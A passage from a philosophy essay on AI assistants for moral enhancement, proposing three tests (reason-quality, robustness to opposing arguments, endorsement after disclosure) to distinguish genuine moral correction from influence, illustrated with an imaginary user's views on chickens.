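Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer the Socratic assistant for this reason, and Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, likewise argues that AI improves people morally only if it strengthens their ability to decide for themselves. But asking questions isn't enough. Most people would hear "Are you sure you want to order the steak?" as an instruction. Users also have to want to think, and some will just want an answer. In the experiment about selling a laptop to an uncle, good reasons did not work significantly better than a bare recommendation.

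All of this is philosophical argument, and the comparison with navigation doesn't establish that moral skill fades in the same way. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai care mainly about whether the user becomes a better person, but the effects on others matter too. A hen would be equally well off whether her owner gave her more space because he was obeying the app or because he understood why she needed it, at least until he stopped using the app.

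### Three tests for a correction

Three tests could help distinguish a correction from mere influence. They apply equally to conversations that narrow concern.

The first test is whether the change depends on the quality of the reasons. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear either sound arguments for giving a group moral consideration or arguments of the same length and tone with a serious flaw. If concern rose by 12 points after the sound arguments and 9 after the flawed ones, only 3 points would depend on the quality of the reasons. The other 9 could come from trust, politeness or thinking about the subject. This test works for groups of participants rather than individuals, because nobody can hear both versions for the first time.

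Someone would have to judge which arguments are sound, and research on AI ethics offers limited help with that. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only 33 asked for any justification. But a user can reach the "right" verdict for a bad reason. It would be fairer to have people who disagree about the conclusion judge the arguments, and to use only the arguments that both sides think are well reasoned.

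The second test is whether the change remains after participants hear the best opposing case. One AI argues for counting a group and another argues against it, with the order reversed for some participants. Suppose concern starts at 20 out of 100. If it ends near 40 in both orders, the new view is fairly robust. If it ends at 42 when the favourable case comes last and 22 when it comes first, people are mostly agreeing with the argument they heard last.

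Volkman and Gabriels, in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose a system that could supply such opponents, using several AI interlocutors trained in different wisdom traditions. But a stubborn person would pass the test with any opinion, and someone with a good view could fail because the opponent was a better debater. Passing means much more if the person can also explain what is wrong with the opposing case.

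The third test is whether the person still endorses the change after learning what the AI's instructions were. If a woman finds out that a company told the chatbot to make her care about refugees, she can reread the conversation and look for anything the chatbot left out. If she then says "I wish I hadn't fallen for that", her change of view was probably not a correction.

Endorsement alone is weak evidence of a correction, because people tend to approve of whatever changed them. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking participants beforehand which methods of persuasion they would accept. People may also reject a good argument because they resent its source. Even a complete copy of the model's instructions wouldn't reveal everything that shaped the conversation, because much of a model's behaviour comes from its training.

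### One user, two designs

Owen, an imaginary user, eats chicken most days. He says that chickens are "too stupid to suffer" and that "they're only chickens" anyway. The first claim is a factual belief, and the second is a judgment about how much chickens matter morally.

Owen tries the advisor first. It offers him a list of values, and he chooses health, price and fair wages but not animal welfare. It recommends a cheap, healthy chicken from a company that pays its workers well. How the chicken lived doesn't affect the recommendation, and Owen's opinion doesn't change, so there is nothing to test.

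Suppose he had also ticked "avoid needless suffering", thinking of people. The advisor tells him to buy lentils instead, and he does. This change would probably fail the first test, because he acted on a recommendation without learning the reasons for it. It would probably fail the second too, because he would have no reply if another AI told him that farm chickens would never have lived without demand for meat. On the third test, he might look at his settings and say "fair enough, I did tick that", endorsing the change without understanding it. Or he might say that he had only meant people and untick the box.

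The Socratic assistant makes Owen give reasons. It asks why he thinks stupid animals can't suffer, and whether a newborn baby can, and he drops the claim. He still says they are only chickens, so it asks about his parrot. He says she is different because she is his, and it asks whether hurting a stranger's parrot would be all right. He thinks not, and he can't find a relevant difference between that parrot and a chicken. His concern for chickens rises from 5 to 35 out of 100.

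For the first test, researchers would give similar users a flawed version of the conversation, perhaps one arguing that chickens must suffer because their eggs break easily. If those users' concern also rose by 30 points, Owen's good reasons probably had little to do with his change, but if it hardly rose, they probably mattered.

For the second, another AI argues that morality is an agreement among beings who can keep agreements, which chickens can't do. Owen answers that babies can't either, but it would still be wrong to hurt one. He also hears the point that the chickens would otherwise never have lived, and replies that giving an animal life doesn't entitle anyone to make it miserable. His rating falls only to 30.

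For the third test, he reads the assistant's instructions. If they were to question his reasons without favouring a conclusion, he has little to object to. If they were to make him care about chickens, he may feel tricked, but he can still review the questions, decide that each was fair and keep his new view. A change that passed all three tests would be good evidence that he had corrected a mistake.

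Owen might instead have accepted that chickens suffer but said that he didn't care about them, or about strangers' parrots. If he had heard and understood the best case against this view and still held it, neither design would have detected an error. Anyone who thinks he is wrong would have to argue that a chicken's pain matters whether or not Owen cares about it, and he might understand every step of that argument and still not care.
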